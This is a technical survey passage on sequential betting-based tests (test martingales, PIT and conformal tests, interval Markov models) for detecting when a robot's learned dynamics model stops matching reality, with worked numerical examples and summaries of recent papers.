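A gambler who suspects that the next state follows a particular distribution has to use it to set payoffs that are fair under every distribution in the uncertainty set. Kurečka and colleagues compare two ways of doing this, both of which start by assigning a positive weight to each possible next state.

The scale construction divides all the weights by the largest expected weight the model allows. Suppose the gambler guesses the windy probabilities correctly and uses 0.95 and 0.05 as weights for a move to the right. The largest expected weight is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815, so the payoffs are 1.17 and 0.06. This bet is fair, but it loses 94% of the gambler's wealth at every slip and would take about 500 steps to raise an alarm.

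The reverse information projection treats the weights as probabilities. It finds the admissible distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the guess, and each outcome's payoff is its guessed probability divided by its probability under that distribution. For the same guess, the closest admissible distribution is 0.85 and 0.15, and the payoffs are the optimal 1.12 and 0.33. The scale construction produces the same bet only if the gambler supplies weights in the ratio of those payoffs.

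The difference matters most when the model is right. If the gambler guesses 0.75 for success and 0.25 for failure, which the model allows, the closest allowed distribution is the guess itself, so both payoffs are 1 and the gambler loses nothing. Under the scale construction, the same weights give payoffs of 1.11 and 0.37, which reduce log-wealth by about 0.17 per step on average if the true success probability is 0.75.

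For interval models the projection takes little computation. The monitor divides each guessed probability by a constant, raises any result below its lower bound to that bound, lowers any result above its upper bound to that bound, and adjusts the constant until the results sum to 1. Suppose a robot should move ahead with probability 0.7 to 0.9, and stay put or slide sideways with probability 0.05 to 0.2 each. The gambler guesses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a constant of 5/3, these become 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12, and the lower bound raises the first value to 0.7. The payoffs are 0.71 for moving ahead and 1.67 for either failure. The two failures have the same payoff because their rescaled guesses are already within bounds, so the bet only tests whether the robot moves ahead too rarely.

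Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for polytopes, every fair bet has a corresponding guess whose projection in this construction gives a bet that pays at least as much in every outcome.

They also prove that betting monitors are complete for polytopic models in the same sense as in Clerico's theorem, meaning that any valid monitor can be replaced by a betting monitor. Unlike in Clerico's theorem, the admissible set may change with the state, the action and the rest of the history.

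The proof requires that if a process follows one admissible model up to some moment and another afterwards, the combined process is also admissible under the null. Robust models satisfy this because they constrain each step separately. The narrower hypothesis that the success probability is one unknown constant between 0.65 and 0.85 does not, since a switch from 0.65 to 0.85 would violate it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that betting is enough to test such a null.

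### Learning the bets on the windy line

When the wind is unknown, the gambler has to learn which bets to place. Kurečka and colleagues compared several ways to learn them on a row of 13 cells, with an agent that chooses "left" 90% of the time. In the wind, this agent moves left and right equally often, so it wanders over the whole row. The table gives each monitor's average detection time at α = 0.05, with the best bets that could be fixed in advance (middle column) and with learned bets (last column).

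| Monitor | What its bets depend on | Best bets fixed in advance | Bets learned while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reference | The true probabilities | 130 steps | – |
| Coordinate-based | Predicted probabilities and cell positions | 175 steps | 350 steps |
| Scoring rule | Predicted probabilities only | 650 steps | 1,200 steps |
| Transition-wise | Current cell, action and next cell | 130 steps | 2,100 steps |

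The reference time agrees with the growth rates above. The best bets gain 0.021 in log-wealth on a move to the left and 0.051 on a move to the right, or 0.024 on average. At that rate, wealth reaches the alarm threshold in about 124 steps, and overshooting the threshold adds a few more.

### Transition-wise tests

The transition-wise monitor adapts the test of Fields and colleagues to interval models. Its bets eventually become as good as those of the informed reference, but it takes 16 times as long because it must learn the effect of the same wind separately in each cell. There are 26 combinations of cell and action. If learning each one reduces log-wealth by about 1.6, a rough figure that ignores the width of the intervals, the monitor must gain about 45 in log-wealth instead of 3. At 0.024 per step, that takes around 1,850 steps, which is close to the measured time.

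Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, ask how fast any such test could be. Their null is that the system is a Markov chain whose transition matrix belongs to a stated set. They prove that every valid test that is sure to detect the change eventually has an expected stopping time of at least

ln(1/α)/*D* − *C*,

where *D* is now the smallest visit-weighted divergence between the true chain and any chain in the null. The correction *C* depends on how slowly the true chain mixes and how rarely it visits its rarest state, but not on α. On the windy line, the first term is about 124 steps. The explicit formula for *C* gives more than that, so at α = 0.05 the lower bound is simply zero. It becomes informative only for much smaller α.

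The test of Sethi and colleagues attains this limit as α tends to zero. It counts transitions, finds the chain in the null that best fits the observed frequencies, and raises an alarm when the remaining mismatch exceeds a threshold that rises with the counts. The rising threshold is expensive. With 13 states and 160 visits to each, it stands at about 574 on the log scale, where a betting monitor needs 3. (A betting monitor pays for learning through lost wealth instead, but on the windy line that came to only about 42.)

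In their simulations at α = 0.05, the mean stopping time was 666 steps with 32 states, 2,517 with 64 and 9,701 with 128. Doubling the number of states roughly quadrupled the stopping time, as expected, since the number of probabilities to learn also quadruples. With 128 states, each step took 0.69 seconds to process, which is too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second.

The same simulations suggest that the threshold is far stricter than necessary. For a correct five-state chain, Sethi and colleagues estimated a false-alarm probability of about 10⁻³⁰, although the limit was 5%. The margin of error is larger than the estimate, but the probability is still a tiny fraction of the limit.

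Its strength is the variety of hypotheses it can test. In one experiment, Sethi and colleagues tested the assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that transition probabilities are linear in a few known features. They used a version of Mountain Car with 64 states and three actions, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Evidence grew steadily against linear models with three, five and seven features, and grew fastest against the three-feature model.

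### Scoring rules and errors that cancel

A scoring rule scores each prediction once the outcome is known. The Brier score, where lower is better, sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. On the line, a successful move scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and a slip scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Scores from every cell and both actions go into the same average, so evidence accumulates even if no state is revisited.

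Henzinger and colleagues use these scores to compute a confidence sequence, an interval around the average score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the average expected score at every step of an unlimited run. The method assumes that the score is bounded and that the true next-state distribution is settled before the model makes its prediction, but it does not assume that the system is Markov.

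Even a correct model has a positive expected score because the transitions are random. On the line, the expected score would be 0.375 if the exact model were right, and the interval model allows at most 0.475. In the wind, with 90% of moves to the left, slips occur 41% of the time and the expected score is 0.535. By Henzinger and colleagues' formula, the interval for the score would typically exclude 0.375 after about 400 steps and 0.475 after about 1,800.

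When the right score is unknown, a differential monitor compares two models on the same data. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight benchmark Markov chains, with five runs of up to 1,000 steps for each setting. One set of tests compared the true chain with a rival model. When the rival's probabilities were inverted, so that rare transitions became common, the monitor selected the true chain after 29 to 52 steps on average. When the rival had only small random errors, the monitor took 71 to 105 steps on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 steps on the other three. A weighted version counts only selected states. In a toy bank-loan example, it did not flag a model that had the wrong mix of applicants but the right approval rates, which were all that mattered for the fairness check.

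Kurečka and colleagues turned the same scores into bets against interval models. Their score-based monitor took 1,200 steps on the windy line, faster than the transition-wise one because it has only a few parameters to learn. But its bets are weaker because they depend only on the predicted probabilities, not on which states have them. The model predicts 0.75 and 0.25 for both actions, so the gambler can bet on "the less likely cell" but not on "the cell to the right". When 90% of moves are to the left, the less likely cell is usually the one to the right, and the bet pays. The ideal bet of this kind would take about 380 steps.

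Now suppose the agent chooses each action half the time. Slips occur on 45% of moves to the left and 5% of moves to the right, so the overall slip rate is 25%, as the model predicts. The model's slip probability is wrong at every step, but the average score is the same as if the model were correct.

The errors need not cancel exactly under the interval model, which allows slip rates from 15% to 35%. If the agent picks its actions at random and chooses "left" between 25% and 75% of the time, the overall slip rate stays within that range. The sequence of successes and slips then has a distribution that the model permits, so no valid monitor that records only this sequence can detect the wind with probability above 5%, however long it runs. Detection depends on the agent's policy as well as on the size of the error. If an engineer tests a scoring-rule monitor with one policy and deploys it with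 another, the monitor may lose all its power without the engineer noticing.

### Features and mixtures

Letting the bets depend on a few well-chosen features of each possible next state solves this problem. Kurečka and colleagues propose a mixture of linear monitors, in which the weight of a next state is the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The coordinate-based monitor uses two features, the logarithm of the predicted probability and the position of the next cell. With coefficients of about 1.4 and 0.7, these weights reproduce the windy probabilities exactly in every cell away from the ends of the line. The gambler has to learn only these two coefficients, and can use a slip observed in cell 3 to improve the bets in cell 11.

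Before the run starts, the monitor draws 300 pairs of coefficients from a normal distribution and splits its capital equally among them. At every step it converts each pair into a fair bet by scaling or projection.

For an exact mixture over the whole normal distribution, Kurečka and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of learning. With *d* features of size at most *B*, and a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, log-wealth after *T* steps trails that of the best fixed coefficients θ* by at most

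‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + *d* ln(1 + 2*BT*σ) + *d*/2.

This bound holds on every trajectory and grows only logarithmically with time. As α tends to zero, the detection time therefore approaches or beats that of the best fixed coefficients.

α = 0.05 is still some way from that limit. Learning doubled the detection time from 175 to 350 steps, which corresponds to a loss of about 3 in log-wealth. The formula's bound on this loss is about 20 in this example, so it is loose. The formula also does not strictly apply to 300 random draws. The simpler bound for finite mixtures does apply, so the log of the total wealth is at most ln 300, or 5.7, below that of the best draw.

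### Results in 23 environments

Kurečka and colleagues tested these monitors on 18 Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection and on five windy gridworlds. The chains describe systems such as communication protocols and unreliable circuits, and range from 4 states to nearly 19 million. For each chain, they monitored the true model and nine corrupted versions of it. Some corruptions were drastic, such as swapping the largest and smallest probabilities in each state, while others added a little noise. In the gridworlds, the model left out the wind. They tested each model in an exact version and four interval versions, for a total of 925 cases. For each case, they used 300 trajectories of 10,000 steps and set α to 0.05.

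In the 148 cases where the model was correct or its bounds contained the truth, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The theorem already guarantees this for any length of run, so the check mainly shows that the software is sound.

To measure detection, Kurečka and colleagues pooled the 210,221 trajectories on which an informed reference monitor raised an alarm. The mixture, which used only features of the predicted probabilities, missed 5.0% of these trajectories. The scoring-rule monitor missed 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. These rates exclude trajectories on which the informed reference raised no alarm, so they do not measure how often a monitor would miss a real change.

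The mixture's advantage in speed was smaller. It raised its alarm earlier than the scoring-rule monitor on 35.3% of trajectories and later on 11.6%. Compared with the transition-wise monitor, it was earlier on 20.4% and later on 12.0%. Most of the rest were ties, probably because many of the corruptions are so severe that any reasonable monitor detects them within a few steps. The transition-wise monitor was competitive on small models, where the system keeps returning to the same states, and on systems whose true probabilities are close to its uniform starting estimate.

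The scoring-rule monitor was faster with projection than with scaling on 77.2% of trajectories and slower on 5.0%, although the scaled version detected more trajectories overall. The mixture monitor performed almost identically with either construction. Its weights are flexible enough to approximate the neutral bet that returns 1 in every outcome, so scaling barely hurts its performance.

The monitors differed much more in the gridworlds. The agent there chose its direction uniformly at random, so on the lines of 100 and 1,250 cells the errors cancelled, and a monitor that used only predicted probabilities could not detect the wind. This includes the mixture when it has no other features. Adding coordinates to the mixture's features nearly doubled the number of trajectories in which it detected the wind. It then detected the wind in 3.0 times as many trajectories as the scoring-rule monitor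 and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. Where both it and the transition-wise monitor detected the wind, the mixture was more than ten times as fast in over 70% of comparisons. The original test of Sethi and colleagues did not detect the wind in any gridworld trajectory.

These results favour the coordinate features because the wind blew in the same direction everywhere, and coordinates are well suited to describing such an error. If the mismatch came from a draining battery, position would be of little use and the monitor would need battery charge or elapsed time. In general, the features matter more than the betting method, and someone has to guess in advance what kind of error to expect. A cautious engineer could split the capital equally between a coordinate-based monitor and a transition-wise one. This would lower the faster monitor's log-wealth by ln 2, a delay of about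 40 steps at the growth rate of the best coordinate bets on the line.

Running time is unlikely to be an obstacle. On one processor core, the slowest benchmark took between 0.02 milliseconds per step for the transition-wise monitor and 6.5 milliseconds for the mixture. That benchmark has only 273 states, but a single state can have 125 possible successors, and running time depends on the number of successors rather than the total number of states. Scoring rules are also fast to compute. Henzinger and colleagues needed about 0.26 milliseconds per step to score a prediction over a million values.

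### Discrete latent states in world models

Some neural networks learn to predict camera images by compressing each one into an internal code, called a latent state, and predicting the next code. In networks such as Dreamer, part of this code is discrete, so the predicted probabilities for that part form a kind of finite-state model. Kurečka and colleagues suggest monitoring these discrete parts but leave it to future work, and several things would have to be in place first.

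An encoder computes the next latent state from the new image, often using the network's memory of earlier steps, so the null hypothesis is that the encoder's output follows the predicted distribution. A dirty lens could trigger an alarm even though the dynamics are unchanged, and an encoder that gives ice and pavement the same code could hide a real change. Engineers would also have to keep the encoder fixed during monitoring or record each prediction before any update. Otherwise, updates could change the codes to fit the predictions.

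There are too many states to count each transition separately. A code made up of 32 variables with 32 values each has about 10⁴⁸ possible states, and a robot would never see the same one twice. Bets would have to rely on features instead, and the network's internal activations are an obvious source. Engineers would have to reduce these to a handful, because the log-wealth lost while learning how to bet on all of them could be too large. With 512 features of size at most 1, the guaranteed limit on that loss is about 4,000 after 1,000 steps.

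If the network predicts the 32 variables as independent given the past, the gambler can place a fair bet on each and multiply the payoffs. An interval model that bounds each variable separately does not imply independence, so the product may be unfair. The average of the 32 payoffs is always fair but usually grows more slowly.

Obtaining the bounds is the hardest part. Engineers can derive intervals for a small chain by counting transitions, but a neural network has no such counts. They could measure its errors on held-out recordings, but that gives an average over many situations. The fairness condition requires the bounds to hold after every history, including in situations the recordings barely cover.

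## Testing predictions of continuous states

Most learned dynamics models predict a continuous next state, usually as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. A gambler can bet against such a prediction with a ratio of densities, as in the wet-ground example, but needs a rival density at every step. Converting each observation into a number between 0 and 1 first is often easier, because the same few bets then work for any model.

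### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an observation is the probability the model assigned to that value or any lower one. In the running example, the model predicted that the robot would advance 10 cm and assigned a probability of 0.31 to an advance of 9.6 cm or less. The robot advanced 9.6 cm, so the PIT value was 0.31.

If the prediction is right, the advance falls below the model's 31% point 31% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage, so the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. This is true whatever happened on earlier steps, so the values are also independent. Any payoff function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 is therefore a fair bet, and the gambler's wealth is a test martingale.

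Different model faults distort PIT values in different ways. The table assumes normal errors. The last column gives the approximate time to an alarm at the 5% level with the best possible bet.

| Fault | PIT values below 0.1 | PIT values above 0.9 | What to bet on | Steps to wealth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| Predicted mean too high by 0.5 standard deviations | 22% | 4% | Low values | 24 |
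| Real spread 1.5 times the predicted spread | 20% | 20% | Both ends | 14 |
| Real spread two-thirds of the predicted spread | 3% | 3% | The middle | 23 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive errors | 10% | 10% | Values close to the last one | 21 |

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, cover the first three faults with one family of bets, the beta densities. A PIT value *u* pays

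*u*^(*a*−1) (1 − *u*)^(*b*−1) / *B*(*a*, *b*),

where the constant *B*(*a*, *b*) makes the average payoff 1. Setting *a* below *b* favours low values, setting both below 1 favours the two ends, and setting both above 1 favours the middle. With *a* = *b* = ½, a PIT value of 0.5 pays 0.64, 0.02 pays 2.3 and 0.001 pays 10. If the real spread is 1.5 times the predicted one, this bet grows almost as fast as the best possible bet. Arnold and colleagues start betting after ten observations and re-estimate *a* and *b* from all past values before each new bet.

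Their software ignores PIT values of exactly 0 or 1, which is valid but risky for a robot. If the robot overshoots the prediction by more than about 8.3 predicted standard deviations, an ordinary computer rounds the PIT value to 1, so the monitor discards the strongest evidence against the model. If the predictions are normal distributions, an engineer can avoid this by betting on the standardised error directly.

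The beta bets do not detect the last fault in the table, because the PIT values are still uniform when pooled over the run. To detect it, the gambler has to bet on the order of the errors, by predicting that the next error has a mean of half the last one and a variance of 0.75. This fault matters to a planner because the total error over a 25-step path has a standard deviation of 6.7 cm when successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 4 cm if they were independent.

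### Uniform values from a wrong model

PIT values can be uniform and independent even when every prediction is wrong. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, each forecast is an equal mixture of the correct normal distribution and a copy shifted by one standard deviation, up or down at random. The upward and downward errors cancel exactly, so a monitor that records only the PIT values cannot detect them. A gambler who also sees the forecast knows the direction of the shift and can reach a wealth of 20 in about 27 steps.

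A dynamics model that has no information about the terrain could fail in this way. Its errors would look right when pooled over grass and pavement but not on each surface separately. As in the windy line example, the remedy is to let the bets depend on more information, in this case the terrain, the action or the forecast itself.

Faults can also cancel over time, because a period of forecasts that are too low can offset a period of forecasts that are too high. Tests on the full sample therefore often miss temporary failures. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the beta bets to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The Bayesian vector autoregressions were systematically overconfident, and their worst failures came in episodes such as the American financial crisis and the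 euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic.

The robot's planner looks 25 steps ahead, so two predictions made one step apart share 24 steps of random noise, and multiplying their payoffs doesn't give a fair bet. Grob and colleagues use a correction from Arnold and colleagues, which splits the predictions into 25 interleaved series, averages the highest wealth each has reached, and multiplies the alarm threshold by *e* ln 25, raising it from 20 to about 175. It is usually simpler to test the one-step predictions, because if each is correct given the full history, the simulated paths are correct too.

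### States with several coordinates

The monitor gets independent PIT values for the coordinates of a robot's state by processing the coordinates in a fixed order. It passes the first coordinate through its predicted distribution, the second through its predicted distribution given the observed value of the first, and so on. Each payoff is then fair given the earlier ones, so the gambler can multiply them.

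Many networks predict each coordinate separately, as if their errors were independent. Suppose the errors in heading and sideways position have a correlation of 0.8. Each coordinate's PIT values are still uniform, so betting on each coordinate separately doesn't reveal the correlation. But when the heading error is one standard deviation, the sideways error averages 0.8 standard deviations, with a spread of only 0.6. Betting on this relationship raises the wealth to 20 in about six steps.

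The chain requires conditional distributions, which some models cannot provide. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) instead reduces the whole vector to a single rank and bets on that rank. The summary used to compute the rank determines which errors the monitor can detect. For example, distance from the predicted state does not distinguish a robot that always drifts left from one that drifts left and right equally often.

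### Models that only produce samples

Some models can simulate a next state but cannot compute its probability. For these models, *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) draws *M* simulated next states at each step and gives a positive score to each of them and to the real outcome. The payoff is *M* + 1 times the real outcome's share of the total score. If the model is right, the real outcome is one more draw from the same distribution, so its expected share is 1/(*M* + 1) and the bet is fair for any score chosen in advance.

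Suppose the score is exp(0.5*x*), where *x* is the robot's shortfall in standard deviations. If the real shortfall is 2 and four simulated ones are −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, the test martingale is multiplied by 1.87, compared with 2.40 using the exact likelihood ratio. Bortolato proves that, for small model errors, *M* samples preserve a fraction *M*/(*M* + 1) of the growth rate, so four samples preserve 80% and sixteen preserve 94%.

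Engineers can train a classifier to tell real outcomes from simulated ones and use its output as the score. In one of Bortolato's simulations, using the classifier's estimated density ratio directly as the payoff gave false alarms in 10% of runs, or 59% when the classifier overfitted. Dividing by the total score reduced both figures to about 3%. Because the classifier had to learn the score, the median alarm came after 198 steps with the cautious classifier, compared with 35 for a gambler who knew the true densities.

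The simulations must start from the current state and use the action the controller actually took. In a test with three possible actions, this procedure gave false alarms in 2.8% of runs. When the simulations used random actions instead, every run with a correct model ended in a false alarm. The monitor also provides no information about actions the controller never takes.

### A monitor for changes in calibration

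*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, March 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which tests for a change in a model's calibration. A model is calibrated if its PIT values are uniform, but PITMonitor's null hypothesis is only that they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which can have any shape. A model that is equally overconfident throughout therefore satisfies the null, while one whose calibration improves halfway through violates it.

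The monitor ranks each PIT value among the earlier ones to get a p-value that is uniform under the null. It then bets with a histogram of past p-values. With 100 bins, the payoff is 100 × (1 + *c*)/(100 + *n*), where *n* is the number of past p-values and *c* is how many of them fell in the same bin as the new one. After 400 steps, the payoff is 2 for a p-value whose bin already holds nine others.

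Because the time of a change is unknown, PITMonitor splits its capital among gamblers who start betting at different steps. The gambler who starts at step τ gets 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the capital, and these shares add up to 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the total wealth of the gamblers who have started reaches 1/α.

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial regression problem, using a neural network that predicts a mean and a variance. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, an established drift detector that compares averages over an adaptive window.

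| Change | PITMonitor detections | PITMonitor mean delay | ADWIN detections | ADWIN mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, everywhere | 96.2% | 77 | 99.1% | 27 |
| Gradual, everywhere | 96.2% | 189 | 99.1% | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 96.2% | 1,919 | 99.1% | 115 |

PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams and raised a false alarm before it in 3.8%. These add up to 100%, which suggests that it eventually detected the change in all streams without a false alarm. ADWIN was faster in all three scenarios and had a false alarm rate of only 0.9%, but unlike PITMonitor it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over an unlimited run. PITMonitor guarantees a false alarm probability of at most 5%, provided its null hypothesis describes the unchanged system.

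For many robots, it is doubtful that the PIT values come from one fixed distribution. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the errors of learned models shift systematically within an episode and typically rise near its end or near contacts. If the predicted variance does not rise with them, the distribution of the PIT values shifts too, and PITMonitor may raise an alarm although nothing has changed in the robot or its environment. A test for uniform PIT values would also raise an alarm, but correctly, because the predicted variance is wrong.

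### Patterns in the errors of physical models

Engineers often describe heat, fluids or ice with partial differential equations and fit a few unknown parameters to measurements. They commonly check whether the remaining errors, called residuals, are about as large as the measurement noise. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) shows that a wrong model can pass this check and proposes an e-process that tests for patterns in the residuals instead.

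The test's null hypothesis is that the residuals are independent normal noise with mean 0 and a known standard deviation σ. Each of 156 "experts" bets that the mean instead follows a particular spatial pattern. The patterns combine 13 shapes (ten sine and cosine waves and three polynomials) with six sizes from 0.5σ to 8σ and either sign. The experts split the starting capital equally, so the test's log-wealth is at most ln 156 (about 5) lower than if the best expert had started with all of it.

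In the first experiment, the fitted family did not include the true equation for diffusion through a material. The resulting root-mean-square error in the solution was 0.57σ, and the size check, which allowed residuals up to 1.5σ, accepted the model in all 200 runs. Yet one predicted value near the boundary was wrong by 15%. The e-process rejected the model in every run, after a median of 44.5 of the 501 observations. With a correct model, it raised a false alarm in one of 200 runs.

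Two harder problems gave similar results. For a viscous flow over a surface with unknown friction, the median alarm came after 19 of 200 observations. For a simulated ice stream, where the accepted model overestimated the flow of ice at the end of the stream by 36%, it came after 37. A sequential test of residual size was faster on the ice stream, needing only 31.5 observations.

The choice of patterns matters more than their number. If the true error pattern is μ* and an expert bets on μ, its log-wealth grows on average by

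(2⟨μ, μ*⟩ − ‖μ‖²) / (2σ²)

per observation, where ⟨μ, μ*⟩ is the average product of the two patterns over the measurement locations and ‖μ‖² is the average square of μ. If the patterns are orthogonal, their average product is zero and the expert loses money however large the real error is. An error orthogonal to every expert's pattern therefore goes undetected. On the ice stream, the main error was a cosine wave of the fifth frequency. A bank of 96 experts that stopped at the third frequency detected it in only 25% of runs, while the full bank detected it in all of them.

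The false-alarm guarantee requires the monitored data to be independent of the data used for fitting. Fitting makes the residuals on the same data depend on one another, so the null hypothesis no longer describes them. For example, if engineers fit a constant offset by least squares, those residuals add up to zero, so an expert who bets on a constant offset must finish with a loss. Kazlauskaite used the same ice-stream data for fitting and monitoring, so the 1% false-alarm rate there is an empirical result that the theorem does not cover. A dynamics model in use avoids this problem because it predicts each transition before it happens, unless engineers refit the model and then score the old transitions again.

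### A test with a tolerance

None of these tests allows for an error that is real but too small to matter. To build one that does, choose a signed error *r* between −1 and 1, such as the robot's shortfall divided by 4 cm, with anything beyond ±4 cm cut off at the limit. The null hypothesis is that the mean of *r*, given the past, is at most ε on every step. The gambler multiplies wealth by

1 + λ(*r* − ε).

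The expected factor is 1 + λ(mean of *r* − ε), which is at most 1 under the null if λ is not negative. The factor must also not be negative. Its smallest value, at *r* = −1, is 1 − λ(1 + ε), so λ can be at most 1/(1 + ε). *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) proves that every test martingale for a bounded quantity with a known conditional mean is a product of factors of this form. The test does not require the errors to be normal or the model to predict a variance.

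With ε = 0.1, the test tolerates an average shortfall of 0.4 cm per step, or 10 cm over a 25-step path. The wet ground in the running example is exactly at this limit. If the true mean is 0.3, or 1.2 cm per step, the expected factor is 1 + 0.2λ, where λ can be at most 0.91. The growth rate depends on how much *r* varies.

| Behaviour of *r* (mean 0.3) | λ | Growth rate per step | Steps to wealth 20 |
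|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.166 | 18 |
| Standard deviation 0.2 (0.8 cm) | 0.90 | 0.154 | 19 |
| 1 on 65% of steps, −1 on 35% | 0.20 | 0.021 | 145 |

The last row is the worst case for a mean of 0.3. With λ = 0.20, log-wealth grows by at least 0.021 per step on average for any distribution with that mean, but the robot in the second row would need about 78 steps to raise an alarm. With λ = 0.90, the gambler in the last row would lose 1.23 in log-wealth per step. Splitting the capital equally between the two values loses little log-wealth compared with using the better one alone, and the robot in the second row would raise an alarm after about 24 steps.

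This test detects the steady drift that a limit on the frequency of large errors misses. To detect drift in either direction, the gambler can put half the capital on *r* and half on −*r*. The drawback of cutting off large errors is that a skid of 40 cm counts no more than one of 4 cm.

### Overconfident variances

A tolerance in centimetres also avoids a common problem with PIT tests. They measure errors relative to the predicted spread, so they can raise alarms over errors too small to matter for planning. Suppose a model predicts the robot's mean advance correctly but gives a standard deviation of 0.1 cm when the real one is 0.2 cm. The best bet on the PIT values correctly raises an alarm after about four steps, because the predicted distribution is wrong. But a planner that uses only the mean would choose the same actions if the standard deviation were corrected, and after 25 steps the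 robot is typically within about 1 cm of its predicted position.

On rough ground, a harmful fault can be slow to trigger an alarm. If a model correctly predicts a standard deviation of 2.4 cm but puts the mean 1.2 cm too far ahead at each step, the best bet takes about 24 steps to trigger one, six times as long as for the harmless fault. By then the robot is nearly 30 cm behind its predicted position.

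Underestimating the variance can also make a test of the mean unreliable. When Kazlauskaite assumed half the true noise level, the experts treated noise as patterns, and 94.5% of runs with a correct mean ended in a false alarm. The false-alarm rate was 23.5% when the assumed level was 80% of the true one, and 6% when it was 90%. Overestimating the noise by 50% gave no false alarms in 200 runs, but delayed the median detection from 49 observations to 137. Kazlauskaite therefore recommends a cautious upper estimate of the noise.

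Engineers can also correct the predicted variance using held-out data before deployment, or use a monitor like PITMonitor that ignores stable overconfidence. But if the controller uses the predicted variance, an alarm about overconfidence is worth acting on. For example, a planner that keeps two predicted standard deviations away from a wall would cross that margin 2.3% of the time if the prediction were right, but 16% of the time if the real standard deviation were twice the predicted one.

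## Conformal test martingales and exchangeability

The tests described so far compare prediction errors with something fixed in advance, such as a predicted distribution, a noise level or a tolerance. An engineer who trusts none of these can still test whether the errors have changed during the run. Conformal test martingales do this by ranking each new error among the earlier ones and betting on the ranks.

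The null hypothesis of a conformal test martingale is that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable. Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a distribution at random and then drawn every value from it independently. A robot's errors can violate exchangeability even when nothing has changed, for instance if large errors come in clusters, so an alarm does not always mean that the dynamics have shifted.

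### Ranking a prediction error

A nonconformity score says how unusual an observation looks. Here it is the size of the prediction error in centimetres. Suppose the first nine errors are 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 1.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, and the tenth is 1.0. The conformal p-value of the tenth error is

*p* = (number of larger scores + τ × number of equal scores) / (number of scores),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that the monitor draws afresh at each step. The new score counts among the ten, and it equals itself. One score (1.1) is larger, so if τ is 0.3, the p-value is (1 + 0.3)/10 = 0.13. An unusually large error gives a small p-value.

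If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For example, three different scores can arrive in six equally probable orders. The second score has two possible ranks among the first two, and the third has three possible ranks among all three. Each of the six combinations of ranks corresponds to exactly one order, so the combinations are also equally probable. Each rank is therefore uniform and independent of the earlier ones. The same argument works for any number of scores, and τ spreads each p-value evenly over the interval for its rank.

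The argument holds for any distribution of the errors, so the model may be biased or overconfident. It does require a scoring rule that treats all observations alike, which a fixed model satisfies. If engineers retrain the model during the run and score each transition with the latest version, later errors may shrink, and the scores are no longer exchangeable even if the transitions are.

### From p-values to wealth

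As with PIT values, any nonnegative payoff function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet. The power bet pays

ε*p*^(ε−1),

for some ε between 0 and 1. Its integral from 0 to *p* is *p*^ε, which equals 1 at *p* = 1, so the bet is fair. With ε = 0.5 it pays 5 when the p-value is 0.01, breaks even at 0.25 and pays 0.5 at 1.

Suppose the robot drives onto ice after the ten errors above, and the gambler starts betting at step 11 with ε = 0.5. In the table, τ is 0.5 throughout to keep the arithmetic simple.

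| Step | Error (cm) | Larger scores so far | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.045 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.41 | 3.32 |
| 13 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.038 | 2.55 | 8.46 |
| 14 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.179 | 1.18 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.58 | 15.8 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 4 | 0.281 | 0.94 | 14.9 |

Wealth climbs quickly at first. But at step 16 the gambler loses money on an error more than twice as large as any on pavement, because the monitor is by then comparing errors on ice with earlier errors on ice.

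The power bet gains only from small p-values, and it loses about 0.19 in log-wealth per step while the errors are exchangeable. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a more cautious bet, the Simple Jumper, to decide when a prediction algorithm needs retraining. The Simple Jumper starts with its capital split equally among five accounts, one for each value of *c* in {−1, −½, 0, ½, 1}, and multiplies each account by 1 + *c*(*p* − ½) at every step. Negative values of *c* bet on small p-values and positive values on large ones. Before each step, the monitor takes a small fraction of every account, say 1%, and redistributes it equally, so an account that has been losing still has some capital if the p-values change direction.

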